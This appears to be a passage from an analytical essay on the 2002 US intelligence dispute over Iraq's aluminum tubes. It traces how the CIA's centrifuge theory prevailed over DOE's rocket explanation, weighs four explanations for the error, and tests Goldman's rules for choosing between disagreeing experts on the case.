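The *Case Study* reviewed a limited selection of the articles on Iraq's weapons and concluded that the format made doubt hard to express. The articles were too short for nuance, and their attention-grabbing headlines had no room for it. Some headlines were more alarming than the articles themselves. The writers often gave no sign of how uncertain a judgment was, and they credited several sources with information that came mainly from one. These findings concern Iraq's weapons in general, so they do not show exactly what the President read about the tubes.

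Repetition made the problem worse, because the CIA typically answered a senior official's question about an article with another article in the same format. One official's questions could therefore produce many articles, and other readers might take the number as a sign that the matter was important or well established. According to Barstow and colleagues, Vice President Cheney's office repeatedly asked the CIA about the tubes.

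The CIA wrote at least 15 reports on the tubes before the NIE, and they kept restating one analyst's main conclusions. A reader who started at even odds and raised the odds for centrifuges by only a fifth after each of 15 reports would finish at 1.2¹⁵, or about 15 to 1 (94 percent). That would treat the reports as independent. If he realized that they repeated a single analysis, he would raise the odds only once, to 1.2 to 1 (55 percent).

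DOE could do little to correct the impression because the CIA sent many of these reports only to senior policymakers, not to other agencies.

### When officials learned of the dissent

Several congressional and intelligence officials who had access to the 15 reports told Barstow and colleagues that not one of them informed policymakers of DOE's dissent. CIA officials insisted that the reports had described the debate at least in general terms. The papers cited in the notes to the *Case Study* partly support the CIA:

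| Date | What the agencies wrote about other views |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2001 | A conventional use "cannot be discounted", but the tubes far exceed what known weapons need, 81 mm rockets included |
| 24 November 2001 | There are "divergent views" about the tubes' use |
| 12 March 2002 | Nothing about DOE's disagreement, according to officials who read the reports |
| 1 August 2002 | The CIA has considered other uses; nothing about other agencies' views |
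| 14 September 2002 | There is a debate about the tubes' use |
| 30 September 2002 | "Some" think conventional weapons more likely |
| October 2002 | DOE and INR think conventional weapons more likely (in the President's Summary of the NIE) |

The critics' claim was therefore too strong, unless they were counting only papers devoted to the tubes. But a reader would not have learned from the words "divergent views" who disagreed or why.

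Officials learned more in conversation. CIA officials said that their analysts had repeatedly explained both positions to Condoleezza Rice's National Security Council staff. A senior administration official confirmed this, recalling at least half a dozen briefings on the tubes, and said he had known of the differing views by late 2001.

Two senior officials said Rice knew of the debate before she discussed the tubes on television on 8 September 2002, but did not hear of the rocket explanation until soon afterward. If so, when she spoke she knew that experts disagreed but had no rival explanation to compare with the CIA's. Another official said the President learned of the debate at about the same time. Cheney's spokesman said the Vice President learned of it at about the time of the NIE, in early October.

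These accounts come from people with reason to protect their superiors or themselves. Senate investigators could not check the accounts, because the Intelligence Committee had agreed to postpone examining the White House's statements and its staff were not allowed to interview White House officials.

### What officials said in September 2002

In August 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, set up a group to coordinate strategy on Iraq. Political and communications advisers met weekly with Rice and other policy staff, and one participant said that part of the task was to "educate the public" (Gellman and Pincus, *Depiction of Threat Outgrew Supporting Evidence*, 2003). Over the next few weeks, the President and his advisers spoke about Iraq's nuclear program with much more confidence than the agencies had expressed in most of their reports.

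| What officials said | What the agencies had written or believed |
|---|---|
| Bush, 7 September: an IAEA report had put Iraq "six months away" from a weapon | There was no new IAEA report, and US agencies thought Iraq could be that quick only if it got the nuclear material abroad |
| Rice, 8 September: the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" | DOE thought them poorly suited to centrifuges and probably for rockets |
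| Cheney, 8 September: he knew "with absolute certainty" that Saddam was buying equipment for a bomb | CIA reports used phrases such as "suggested" and "could mean" |
| Bush, 12 September, to the United Nations: Iraq had sought tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon" | The agencies disagreed about whether the tubes were for that |

On the same program where he claimed certainty, Cheney said the government might have only 10, 20 or 30 percent of the evidence. Having so little of the evidence can justify worry about what the rest would show, but it is hard to reconcile with certainty about it.

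In his speech of 26 August, Cheney named only one source for the claim that Iraq had resumed its nuclear efforts, the defector Hussein Kamil. Kamil, who had been dead for more than six years, had told his interviewers in 1995 that the enrichment programs stopped at the start of the Gulf War and had not resumed.

The CIA shares the blame for some of these statements. Rice's claim that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear programs closely resembles the claim in the agency's first report, of April 2001, that the tubes had little other use. According to the *Case Study*, talking points the CIA prepared for a meeting of the President's senior advisers on 28 August 2002 called the tubes "destined for a gas centrifuge program" and evidence of "clear intent". On 11 September the White House asked the agency to check a passage containing almost the same sentence that Bush used at the United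 Nations the next day. The CIA suggested no changes.

The public had even less chance than Congress of hearing the other side. On 8 September, The New York Times published a front-page story that relied on unnamed administration officials and did not mention any dispute. That morning on Fox News, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the tubing that "we saw in reporting just this morning". The newspaper had its information from officials, who had theirs from the CIA, but a viewer could easily have counted the newspaper and the officials as separate confirmation.

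Albright says he told one of the reporters, Judith Miller, about the experts' objections before the Times returned to the subject on 13 September. The newspaper then mentioned the debate for the first time, in the sixth paragraph of an article on page A13. One unnamed official dismissed the debate as a "footnote, not a split", and another claimed that the best experts at laboratories like Oak Ridge supported the CIA. A senior Oak Ridge official later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the vast majority of the laboratories' experts disagreed with the CIA.

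Those experts could not easily correct the newspaper because, on the day the article appeared, DOE ordered its employees not to discuss the tubes with reporters. The department later said it was protecting nuclear secrets and had made no effort to suppress dissent. The order applied to scientists who rejected the centrifuge theory, while officials who supported it were talking to the press anonymously. The Washington Post ran a brief article about Albright's criticisms on page A18, and many other newspapers printed nothing about them.

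### The table without the rocket

When Joe, the CIA's leading advocate of the centrifuge theory, briefed the IAEA in January 2003, one of his 40 classified slides had a table that compared the tubes with two old centrifuge designs, listing features such as length, diameter and material. Albright describes how well each object matched the tubes, including the rocket that Joe left out:

| Object | Was it in Joe's table? | How well did it match the tubes? |
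|---|---|---|
| Beams centrifuge | Yes | Partly |
| An older Zippe centrifuge | Yes | Partly |
| Iraq's 81 mm rocket | No | In every respect |

An American who took part in the dispute told Albright that senior US officials saw the table. Albright does not name the officials, and nobody else has confirmed this. The NIE, however, included a similar chart that also left out the rocket, so policymakers did receive at least one such comparison.

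A non-expert could have studied Joe's table carefully without finding anything wrong. If he had checked the figures for the two centrifuges, he might have found them accurate. Neither centrifuge was a perfect match, but the partial matches would still have looked significant because the table showed no better one. He could have noticed that the rocket was missing only if he already knew that Iraq made a rocket of this size.

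According to Albright, DOE's specialists had reviewed the presentation and sent corrections, which the CIA ignored. Agencies normally review one another's briefings before presenting them to a UN body. An official who saw only the finished slides would not have known that DOE had objected.

In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush called the tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production" without mentioning DOE's doubts. An official who had helped check the address told Barstow and colleagues that its writers chose this wording to reflect those doubts, because it stopped short of claiming that Iraq was using the tubes in centrifuges. Few listeners could have detected a doubt in the word "suitable", which also misstated DOE's view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges.

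### Powell's argument

A week later Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. He had probably heard more of the argument for rockets than any other member of the cabinet. In late 2001 his own intelligence bureau, INR, had sent him reports disputing the centrifuge theory. In December 2002 Mohamed ElBaradei and Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, met him in Washington and explained findings that cast serious doubt on the theory. Powell told them the tubes were giving him a headache.

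INR's analysts objected again when they saw drafts of Powell's speech, warning of "egregious errors" and "highly misleading" claims about the tubes. In one draft, the CIA wanted him to say that the pressure of rolling a tube under his hand on the table would deform it enough for Iraq to reject it. Powell dropped that line and softened others. DOE sent comments too. Powell's changes show that Albright exaggerates, at least about INR, when he says that Powell's team ignored the comments from both.

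In the speech, Powell said he was "no expert on centrifuge tubes" and offered his opinion "as an old army trooper". He then made an argument that anyone could follow:

1. Iraq wanted the tubes made far more precisely than the United States requires for comparable rockets.
2. Iraq was unlikely to build its weapons to a higher standard than the Americans did.
3. Each batch of tubes that American officials had examined was more precise than the last.
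4. Nobody would take such trouble over a rocket that would soon blow itself to pieces.

Powell's argument sounded convincing because he had spent his career in the army and seemed careful, admitting that he was not an expert and that the experts disagreed. His listeners could also judge for themselves whether Iraq was likely to make rockets to a higher standard than American manufacturers did, and most people would agree that it makes little sense to spend extra money on a rocket that will be destroyed when it is used.

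But Powell's argument depended on a comparison with American rockets that his listeners could not check. INR had warned him about this claim two days earlier, saying that the most comparable American rocket, the Mark 66, had "similar tolerances". INR may have overstated the similarity, since Albright likens the American tolerances to those of the tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s, and Iraq's later orders were tighter. Powell still told the Council that the tolerances "far" exceeded American requirements, without mentioning that his own analysts disagreed. He also did not mention that Iraq was making a rocket from tubes of this size, or that its engineers had given inspectors ordinary reasons for wanting more precision.

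Powell's remark about the rocket blowing up was also misleading. Albright points out that the tubes were for the motor, which has to be sound at launch, and that the explosive is in the warhead. Powell's military experience made his reasoning more persuasive, but his argument was about manufacturing rocket motors, which few soldiers need to know about.

Powell's judgment also drew on the CIA's. Albright, citing The Washington Post, reports that CIA briefers, using Joe's work, had told Powell that Iraq was paying for precision that would not make its rockets more useful. When Powell repeated this argument as an old soldier's common sense, his listeners had no way of knowing it came from the CIA.

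Powell told the UN Security Council that "most US experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. This was true of the agencies that had taken a position in the National Intelligence Estimate, but probably not of the centrifuge specialists who had studied the tubes. Powell attributed the opposing view to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves". Houston Wood, a centrifuge designer who had advised the Department of Energy, called this "a slap in the face" because it grouped the department's scientists with Saddam's government.

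The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, later explained that Powell's task was to present the views of the United States, so he followed the intelligence agencies' overall judgment as their director conveyed it. That is a reasonable defense of accepting the majority's conclusion, but it does not explain why Powell used a comparison that his own bureau had told him was wrong, or why he said there was "no doubt in my mind" that Iraq's purchases showed it was pursuing material for a bomb.

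Powell left out some of the claims he was offered, including that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but he kept defending the claim about the tubes. On 7 March, the day ElBaradei reported that there was no evidence of any use for them except rockets, Powell told the Council that Iraq's requirements were at least 50 percent more exact than usual for rocket motors. American analysts found and photographed a nearly identical tube in Iraq, marked with the Italian manufacturer's logo and the words "81mm rocket". According to Gellman and Pincus, Powell and others continued to call the rocket explanation implausible after that.

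### When senators heard both sides

Powell, who had taken a side in the dispute, described it briefly to his audience. More than four months earlier, some members of Congress had heard each side argue its own case.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had spent several weeks examining the administration's claims for its chairman, Joseph Biden. He helped organize two classified briefings for the committee and its staff in late September 2002. According to Albright, the CIA relied mainly on the tubes' strength and precision, and DOE's experts on their dimensions and coating.

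Neither side could produce a fact that made the other concede. But Albright says many committee members came to think the tubes were more likely meant for rockets than for centrifuges. These members knew no more about engineering than other senators, but they could hear each side answer the other. If a CIA briefer had shown them a comparison that left out the Iraqi rocket, someone in the room could have pointed out the omission.

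Other sources confirm only part of this story. The *Case Study* says that the CIA, DOE and INR presented their views to the relevant congressional committees at about this time, but it does not name the Foreign Relations Committee or describe anyone's reaction. Barstow and colleagues also report closed hearings that month at which members of Congress heard about the debate. Albright's claim that the briefings changed minds therefore has no independent support. He was also campaigning against the centrifuge theory, and he does not say who was persuaded or how many.

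Even if he is right, this was one committee, and nobody recorded what its members thought beforehand. Zimmerman, who helped arrange the briefings, was skeptical of the CIA's theory, and his skepticism may have influenced what the senators heard or whom they trusted. DOE's speakers may also have explained their position better. An audience can also hear both sides of a dispute and choose the wrong one.

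Most members of Congress heard little of the argument. Some members could have seen a formal estimate sooner. On 22 July Bob Graham, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for one that would include an assessment of Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office did not pass the request to the officers responsible for weapons. A senior intelligence official told Gellman and Pincus that the White House preferred not to have an estimate because it did not want "a lot of footnotes and disclaimers". After Senator Richard Durbin made a new request on 9 September, the agencies had three weeks to write one.

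The committee received the classified NIE on 2 October, nine days before the Senate voted on war. It was 90 pages long, nearly twice the usual length. The agencies stated twice that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about the program than they had before the Gulf War.

The agencies also issued an unclassified paper, which said that "most" specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges but "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Senator John Kerry, who had not read the classified estimate and relied on a briefing from Tenet, cited the public paper when he explained his vote for the war resolution. He said that all US intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons.

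Senators who knew more about the tubes could not easily tell the others. Several Democrats said secrecy rules had kept them from discussing what they heard in closed hearings. A senior CIA official recalled warning members not to mention rockets in public, because Iraq would then use rockets as its explanation for the tubes.

The Senate passed the war resolution 77 to 23 on 11 October. Graham voted against it, partly because the dispute over the tubes had strengthened his doubts about the CIA. Senator John Edwards, who also sat on the Intelligence Committee, voted for it and said that Saddam was doing everything he could to build nuclear weapons. Edwards could have voted this way whichever side he took on the tubes, since even DOE believed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program.

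## Four explanations of why the wrong reading prevailed

In April 2001 a few CIA analysts concluded that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. By October 2002 most of the intelligence agencies agreed with them, and senior officials were repeating the claim in public with little sign of doubt. People who have studied the affair give four different explanations: bad engineering, a prior belief that Iraq would rebuild its nuclear program, the way agencies vote and share information, and an administration that wanted a case for war.

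Any of the four explanations could account for the wrong answer in October 2002, so the answer alone does not help to choose between them. The more useful evidence is when the CIA adopted its view, who resisted it, and what the agency did when someone offered to check it.

### Bad engineering

Michael Levi wrote the Brookings article on the tubes a week after the Senate Intelligence Committee released its report in July 2004. He complained that critics had focused so much on the CIA's handling of uncertainty and the administration's exaggerations that they had overlooked "sheer technical incompetence".

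The five mistakes he listed were elementary: the false match with Zippe's centrifuge, the wrong wall thickness, the borrowing from a second design, the comparison with American rockets and the misjudged price. Avoiding them required no secret intelligence from Iraq. Other mistakes in the NIE look like carelessness. According to the *Case Study*, the NIE misidentified a front company and what it was trying to buy. The company behind the first tube order was looking for machines that test objects by spinning them at high speed. Reporting this correctly would hardly have weakened the CIA's case.

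But all five of Levi's examples favored centrifuges, and people who are merely careless should sometimes err in the other direction. If the five mistakes were independent and equally likely to favor either side, the chance that all five would favor centrifuges was 1 in 32. The real chance was higher, because one mistake can lead to another and Levi took his examples from a report on why the CIA was wrong, which was unlikely to include mistakes that favored rockets.

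Incompetence is an even weaker explanation for why the CIA refused to look up the Italian rocket's specifications in September 2002, because one of its own officers had recognized that this information was missing.

Levi recommended remedial courses in logic and math. These might have stopped someone from combining two centrifuges into one, but the mistakes did not always come from a lack of skill. The experienced centrifuge specialists on the CIA's outside panel were wrong about rockets too.

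### A belief that Iraq would start again

The WMD Commission thought a prior belief explained both the direction of the mistakes and the lack of interest in checking them. The *Case Study* accepts that Iraq's past gave analysts good reason for suspicion. But over time this suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to ask for proof that Iraq did not have weapons programs. Some then treated evidence against their view as a sign of Iraqi deception.

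Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, reached a similar diagnosis in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He found that analysts had favored confirming evidence, failed to test other explanations and ignored negative evidence. He also noted that CIA analysts new to a subject start with their office's finished reports rather than raw reports from the field, and so learn the office's established view first. Jervis disclosed that he chaired a CIA advisory panel and had led a small team that studied the Iraq failure, so he was not a detached observer, but he still criticized the agency.

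The main difficulty for this explanation is that DOE shared the belief and still thought the tubes were for rockets. Suspicion alone was therefore not enough to make someone misread them. DOE's specialists also had the dimensions of Iraq's rocket and had spoken to Zippe.

The CIA and DIA held that without the tubes they would not have judged that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Three months before the first reports of the tubes, the agencies had seen no firm evidence of a restart. So the analysts who first saw the tubes cannot have been fitting them to a settled belief that the program was running again. They expected it to restart, and the tubes looked like the sign they had been waiting for. After that, the belief that the program had restarted strengthened the belief that the tubes were for centrifuges, and vice versa.

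The remedy is to test the rival explanation as hard as the favored one, which here meant getting the Italian specifications. Simply being less suspicious would not solve the problem, because analysts can also miss real threats. Jervis suggests that in the 1940s the CIA was so sure the Soviet Union lacked uranium that it missed signs of large-scale enrichment and overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb.

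In his later book, *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis concluded that better work on Iraq would have made the agencies' judgments "less certain" without making them fundamentally different. That is persuasive for Iraq's weapons programs as a whole, since the agencies had little evidence beyond Iraq's history and a few bad sources, but it is less persuasive for the tubes. The commissioners thought an even-handed assessment should have led the agencies to conclude that the tubes were more likely for rockets, which is a different conclusion, not just a less certain one. The CIA and DIA would then have lost the evidence their wider judgment depended on. They could still have worried about Iraq's intentions, but they would have had to say, as INR did, that nobody had shown the nuclear program was under way.

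### Votes and withheld information

Albright put much of the blame on procedure. He said that agencies that knew nothing about centrifuges had the same vote as DOE, and that the CIA controlled much of what other people saw. One of Tenet's senior officials made a similar complaint to the commissioners, saying that the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE" even on subjects that one agency knows far better than the other.

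This explains well how the CIA's view spread to "most agencies". The commissioners warned that the phrase can hide a dissenter who knows more than the majority. Jervis also blamed Tenet's management, according to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's book. The review gives the fight over the tubes as its example.

But a different voting rule might not have produced a different answer:

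| Who decides | Result |
|---|---|
| Every agency, with one vote each | Centrifuges |
| Only agencies that had analyzed the tubes as rotors (CIA, DIA, DOE) | Centrifuges, by two to one |
| The official authority on each subject (DOE on centrifuges, NGIC on rockets) | No answer, since each thought the tubes a poor fit for its own subject |
| The agency that had published the dimensions of Iraq's rocket (DOE) | Rockets |

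Taking the vote away from agencies that only read satellite images or intercept messages would still have left DOE in the minority. Deferring to the official rocket experts would have let NGIC decide the rocket question, and NGIC was wrong. The rule in the bottom row works, but whoever writes it must already know that the comparison with Iraq's rocket is the one that matters.

INR also counts against a purely procedural explanation, since it worked under the same rules, had no centrifuge engineers and still chose correctly. The vote cannot explain the origin of the CIA's view, which the agency had already held for nearly eighteen months. More time might have produced a better debate, since the agencies held one marathon meeting on the NIE instead of the usual several rounds of discussion. But the officers and analysts who drafted the NIE thought the deadline had probably not changed its main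 judgments.

A more modest reform would have been to print the agencies' reasoning side by side. The commissioners thought this might have exposed the contradiction between the CIA's reasons and DOE's. It would have taken almost no effort, and readers could have compared the arguments without first deciding which expert to trust.

### What the White House wanted

Other writers focus on the policymakers who received the intelligence. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argued that leaders who commit to a controversial policy have a strong reason to make intelligence agencies endorse it. The public assumes the agencies have secret information, so their support is unusually persuasive. By his account, the Bush administration largely ignored intelligence on Iraq's weapons until the summer of 2002. Then senators asked for firmer evidence, and the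 White House began pressing the agencies to support its position.

Rovner returned to the case in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He describes pressure that came largely through repeated questions. He quotes Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, who explained that when officials ignore an analyst's reports and keep asking "What about this?", an ambitious analyst learns what they want to hear. Publication then made the agencies slower to rethink their conclusions, because changing them would have meant admitting a public mistake. Rovner found that they did not seriously reconsider even when inspectors returned to Iraq and reported no sign of a revived nuclear program.

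Paul Pillar, the CIA's senior analyst for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, pointed out that Democrats in Congress had asked for the NIE, that neither Bush nor Rice read all of it at the time, and that the public campaign was under way before the agencies wrote it (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, 2012). The estimate can hardly have persuaded the administration to start that campaign. Consortium News paired Pillar's criticism with the minutes of a British meeting in July 2002, at which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said of Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

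For the tubes, the trouble with this explanation is the dates. The CIA described them as follows before and after the summer of 2002:

| Date | The CIA's description |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2001 | "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program" |
| 20 June 2001 | "more consistent" with centrifuges, though the agency was considering other uses |
| 15 December 2001 | "destined for use in Iraqi gas centrifuges" |
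| 28 August 2002 | "destined for a gas centrifuge program" |
| September 2002 | "most likely for gas centrifuges" |

The wording was as strong in 2001 as it was in 2002. Rovner himself dates both the CIA's view and DOE's objection to April 2001, when he thinks the White House was paying little attention. That was also five months before the attacks of 11 September.

Jervis at first thought political pressure explained the error, but he changed his mind, partly because the agencies had reached most of their conclusions before the pressure mounted. He defended his view in a 2010 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books with the writer Thomas Powers, who had reviewed his book. Jervis wrote that foreign intelligence services had reached similar conclusions, even in countries that opposed the war. He also doubted that the CIA had given way on weapons, because it had refused to confirm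 a link between Saddam and terrorism that the White House badly wanted.

Powers denied that the foreign services had agreed, and the British and Australians were more cautious than the CIA about the tubes. On terrorism, Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, replied in the Duck of Minerva article that officials contest the issues on which they think they can win. An agency that resists pressure on one claim may be more willing to give in on another. The dates are therefore Jervis's best argument, but they show only that political demand did not create the CIA's reading.

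Political pressure may have helped to keep the wrong reading alive. Jervis allowed for "politicization late in the day", when analysts saw that war was coming and got out of the way. Powers answered that late in the day is when it counts. I think he has a point, because by the autumn of 2002 the important question was whether anyone would make the CIA look again. Soon after Cheney's speech of 26 August, the CIA refused to get the Italian specifications. That timing would fit Powers's view, but the CIA's stated reason, that it had already made its judgment, fits the Commission's explanation better, and the *Case Study* mentions no link between the refusal and the White House.

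The President did not press for a second look either. Pfiffner's *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* describes a briefing on 21 December 2002 at which the CIA's leaders showed Bush their evidence on Iraq's weapons. Bush was unimpressed and asked whether this was the best they had. He told his aides to prepare a more effective presentation, but Pfiffner found no indication that he insisted on a fundamental reanalysis.

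### The finding of no pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee and the WMD Commission both found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The commissioners questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them denied that it had. The CIA's Ombudsman for Politicization also found no evidence of politicization, under a definition that includes unintentional slanting to please policymakers. His formal inquiry, in November 2003, was about the agency's apparent delay in reassessing its views after the invasion. He did think that no CIA analysts had ever worked under more pressure to produce so much, for so long, for such senior people.

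These denials are good evidence against crude bullying but weaker evidence against the kind of pressure Cannistraro described. An analyst who had drifted toward a welcome answer might not know it, and would have little reason to admit it if he did. Analysts at WINPAC told the commissioners that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. The National Intelligence Council's officer for the Near East, probably Pillar, told them of a "zeitgeist" that came partly from a growing conviction that war was inevitable, but he denied that it had dictated the analysts' conclusions.

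The Commission also lacked authority, under the executive order that created it, to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. It interviewed several policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. Its finding that analysts did not bend under pressure therefore leaves open whether officials exaggerated the intelligence. Pfiffner objects that the two inquiries made officials look like "innocent victims" of bad intelligence, when they had consistently ignored evidence that did not suit them.

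Rovner and the commissioners would also describe the same conversation differently. In the letter that introduces the full *WMD Report*, the commissioners told the President that sharp questioning of the agencies is "a necessary part of the intelligence process" and not politicization. Rovner treats repeated questioning as a form of pressure. Whether such questioning helps depends largely on whether officials question the answers they like as hard as those they dislike. Asking the CIA why the tubes could not be for rockets would have helped it, but repeatedly asking what else pointed to centrifuges would have produced a longer list of weak evidence.

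On this evidence, the CIA first arrived at its reading mainly because it knew little about Iraq's rocket and expected Iraq to build centrifuges. Other agencies then adopted the reading through a process that gave them little information about who knew what. Political demand does not explain either step well, but it helps explain why officials spoke with such certainty in 2002 and why so few people in power wanted to reopen the question.

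### What changed after 2004

Congress and the agencies mostly tried to correct the analysts' assumptions and procedures. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It required the director to ensure that the agencies used "red teams", which argue against the prevailing view, and to name someone to hear analysts' complaints about bias.

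According to the *Case Study*, by March 2005 the National Intelligence Council also required the agencies that collect intelligence to verify that their sources for each NIE were reliable. The council had also become more open in its recent estimates about gaps, weak sources and disagreements. The commissioners doubted that such broad reforms would be enough for NGIC and WINPAC, and urged the new director to consider rebuilding or reorganizing them.

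Checking sources was a sensible response to the failure over biological weapons, where the agencies had relied on an informant who made up his claims. It would have done little for the tubes, because the agencies had samples and disagreed about what they were for. Being open about disagreement would have helped more, but only if readers also learned what the dissenters knew, since the 2002 estimate had already printed the dissents.

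Red teams have a mixed record. Jervis mentions one in Israeli intelligence that persuaded nobody. He also thinks research by Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, who compared appointed devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, casts doubt on the method. In 2002 the CIA did not need to appoint anyone to argue that the tubes were for rockets, because DOE sincerely held that view and was already arguing for it.

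Real dissenters need some protection, however. In late 2003 two WINPAC analysts pressed their managers to correct the center's errors, one about biological weapons and the other about chemical weapons. Both told the Commission that they had to leave, and one said that his office director had accused him of "making waves". In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views. The figure was 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate, so reorganizing one center would have left much of the problem in place.

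The reformed agencies faced an important test in 2007, when they wrote an estimate on Iran. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis for the new director, had spent the previous eighteen months changing how analysts worked, partly by introducing a new course. A review of his book in E-International Relations quotes him as saying that "we had to be seen to have gotten it right". One estimate cannot show whether the changes made analysts more accurate, especially when the account comes from the man who made the changes.

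Zeckhauser (2012) was more critical, drawing on nearly 400 declassified National Intelligence Estimates and the leading texts on analytic method to argue that current techniques try to eliminate uncertainty, which is often impossible, when they should assess it. This can make estimates less accurate and less clear, Zeckhauser argued. For the tubes, assessing uncertainty would have meant giving a separate probability for each use. The 2002 estimate did not even include a separate confidence level for the tubes.

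*When the World's at Stake*, a later article in War on the Rocks, argues that improving analysts' methods has become an industry that distracts from the people who use intelligence to make decisions. The objection is fair in this case. Rice reportedly knew that the experts disagreed before she spoke about the tubes on television, and training for analysts would not have stopped her.

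## Rules for choosing between experts, tried on the case

Officials and senators who had to choose between the CIA and DOE faced what philosophers call the novice/two-expert problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and someone who cannot judge the subject has to decide which to believe. The standard treatment is *Experts*, by Alvin Goldman, a philosopher then at the University of Arizona. Goldman published it in July 2001, the same month that Joe, the CIA's leading advocate of the centrifuge theory, explained that theory to the IAEA, so he cannot have picked his rules to suit the answer in this case.

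Goldman's novice has no views on the subject that he trusts enough to use. A centrifuge engineer can test another engineer with questions he already knows the answers to, but a senator cannot. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees.

John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because he lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that someone can lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He suggested five places to look for such grounds:

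1. the arguments the experts make for their own view and against their rival's
2. agreement from other experts
3. credentials, and what other experts think of the two rivals
4. the rivals' interests and biases
5. their track records

### What each cue showed in September 2002

The table applies these cues from the position of an official who could read the classified reports but knew no engineering. The last row narrows "credentials" to experience with centrifuges themselves.

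| Cue | What the official could see | Side it favored | Did it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Many CIA papers with little of DOE's case in them, and a few briefings by both sides | CIA on paper, perhaps DOE in person | Yes, on paper |
| Agreement | Most agencies sided with the CIA | CIA | Yes |
| Credentials | NGIC was the authority on rockets, DOE on centrifuges | Divided | NGIC's did |
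| Interests and biases | The CIA had raised the alarm and had to defend it | DOE, slightly | No |
| Track record | The agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991 | CIA, as people used it | Yes |
| Work on centrifuges | Most engineers who had built or run them doubted the theory | DOE | No |

A conscientious official who gave Goldman's five cues equal weight would probably have sided with the CIA. Goldman does not recommend adding them up, and he gives reasons to distrust several of them.

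He thinks arguments can help even a novice who cannot follow them. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never rebuts hers, the novice may reasonably infer that she knows more. But the CIA had an answer to almost everything, such as that Iraq would build what it could or that it was hiding something.

An official could have noticed that an appeal to Iraqi deception could be used to dismiss almost any evidence. Greg Thielmann, who ran INR's weapons proliferation office, recalled Joe as "very convinced, but not very convincing". He said this to Barstow and colleagues in 2004, when he knew who had been right. In 2001 a reader could easily have mistaken the CIA's confidence for knowledge. DOE's team called centrifuge use "credible but unlikely". This was more careful than the CIA's claim that the tubes had little other use, but it also sounded weaker.

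An official who compared the analysts' résumés would have leaned toward DOE. Barstow and colleagues report that Joe had a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and had learned to test and operate centrifuges at Oak Ridge. After the government cancelled that project in 1985, he spent a decade analyzing hazards at reactors, refineries and other plants, and entered intelligence work only in 1997. DOE's team included scientists who had designed and worked on centrifuges for decades. Goldman distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it, and the official could see only the reputation because the reports came to him from the CIA, not from Joe.

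On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Nobody at the CIA or DOE stood to make money from the tubes, but their other interests favored DOE a little. The CIA would have been embarrassed to withdraw its warning after stopping a shipment, while DOE believed Iraq was reviving its nuclear program and so had no obvious motive to dismiss the evidence.

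### The record that officials used against DOE

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right proves his expertise even to people who can't do the calculation.

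By that standard, the underestimate of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 was a poor guide to the tubes dispute. Both the CIA and DOE had made that error, and it concerned the size of a hidden program rather than the purpose of a tube.

Vice President Cheney knew the intelligence agencies' failures well. Barstow and colleagues list the Bay of Pigs invasion, the underestimate of Iraq and the attacks of 11 September. These failures were at least as good a reason to doubt the CIA as to doubt DOE. But Cheney had long believed that Americans underestimate their enemies, and someone who interprets the failures that way will tend to believe whichever agency gives the more alarming assessment.

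Knowing how often each group had correctly identified the purpose of an ambiguous purchase would have been more useful. Such a record is hard to build because, even when acting on a judgment succeeds, the success may not show that the judgment was right. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that a driver can tell whether his new brake pads work, but this does not show that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, the seizure in Jordan succeeded in keeping the tubes out of Iraq, so nobody could see what Iraq would have done with them.

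### When five opinions count as one

Most of the agencies agreed with the CIA, and agreement among experts is normally good evidence. Albright reports that Peter Zimmerman, the physicist who advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that majority votes make poor science. Goldman explains when a majority view among experts is poor evidence.

Suppose agency A says the tubes are for centrifuges, and an official has already taken its opinion into account. Agency B then agrees. The official should multiply his odds by

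P(B agrees with A, if A is right) / P(B agrees with A, if A is wrong)

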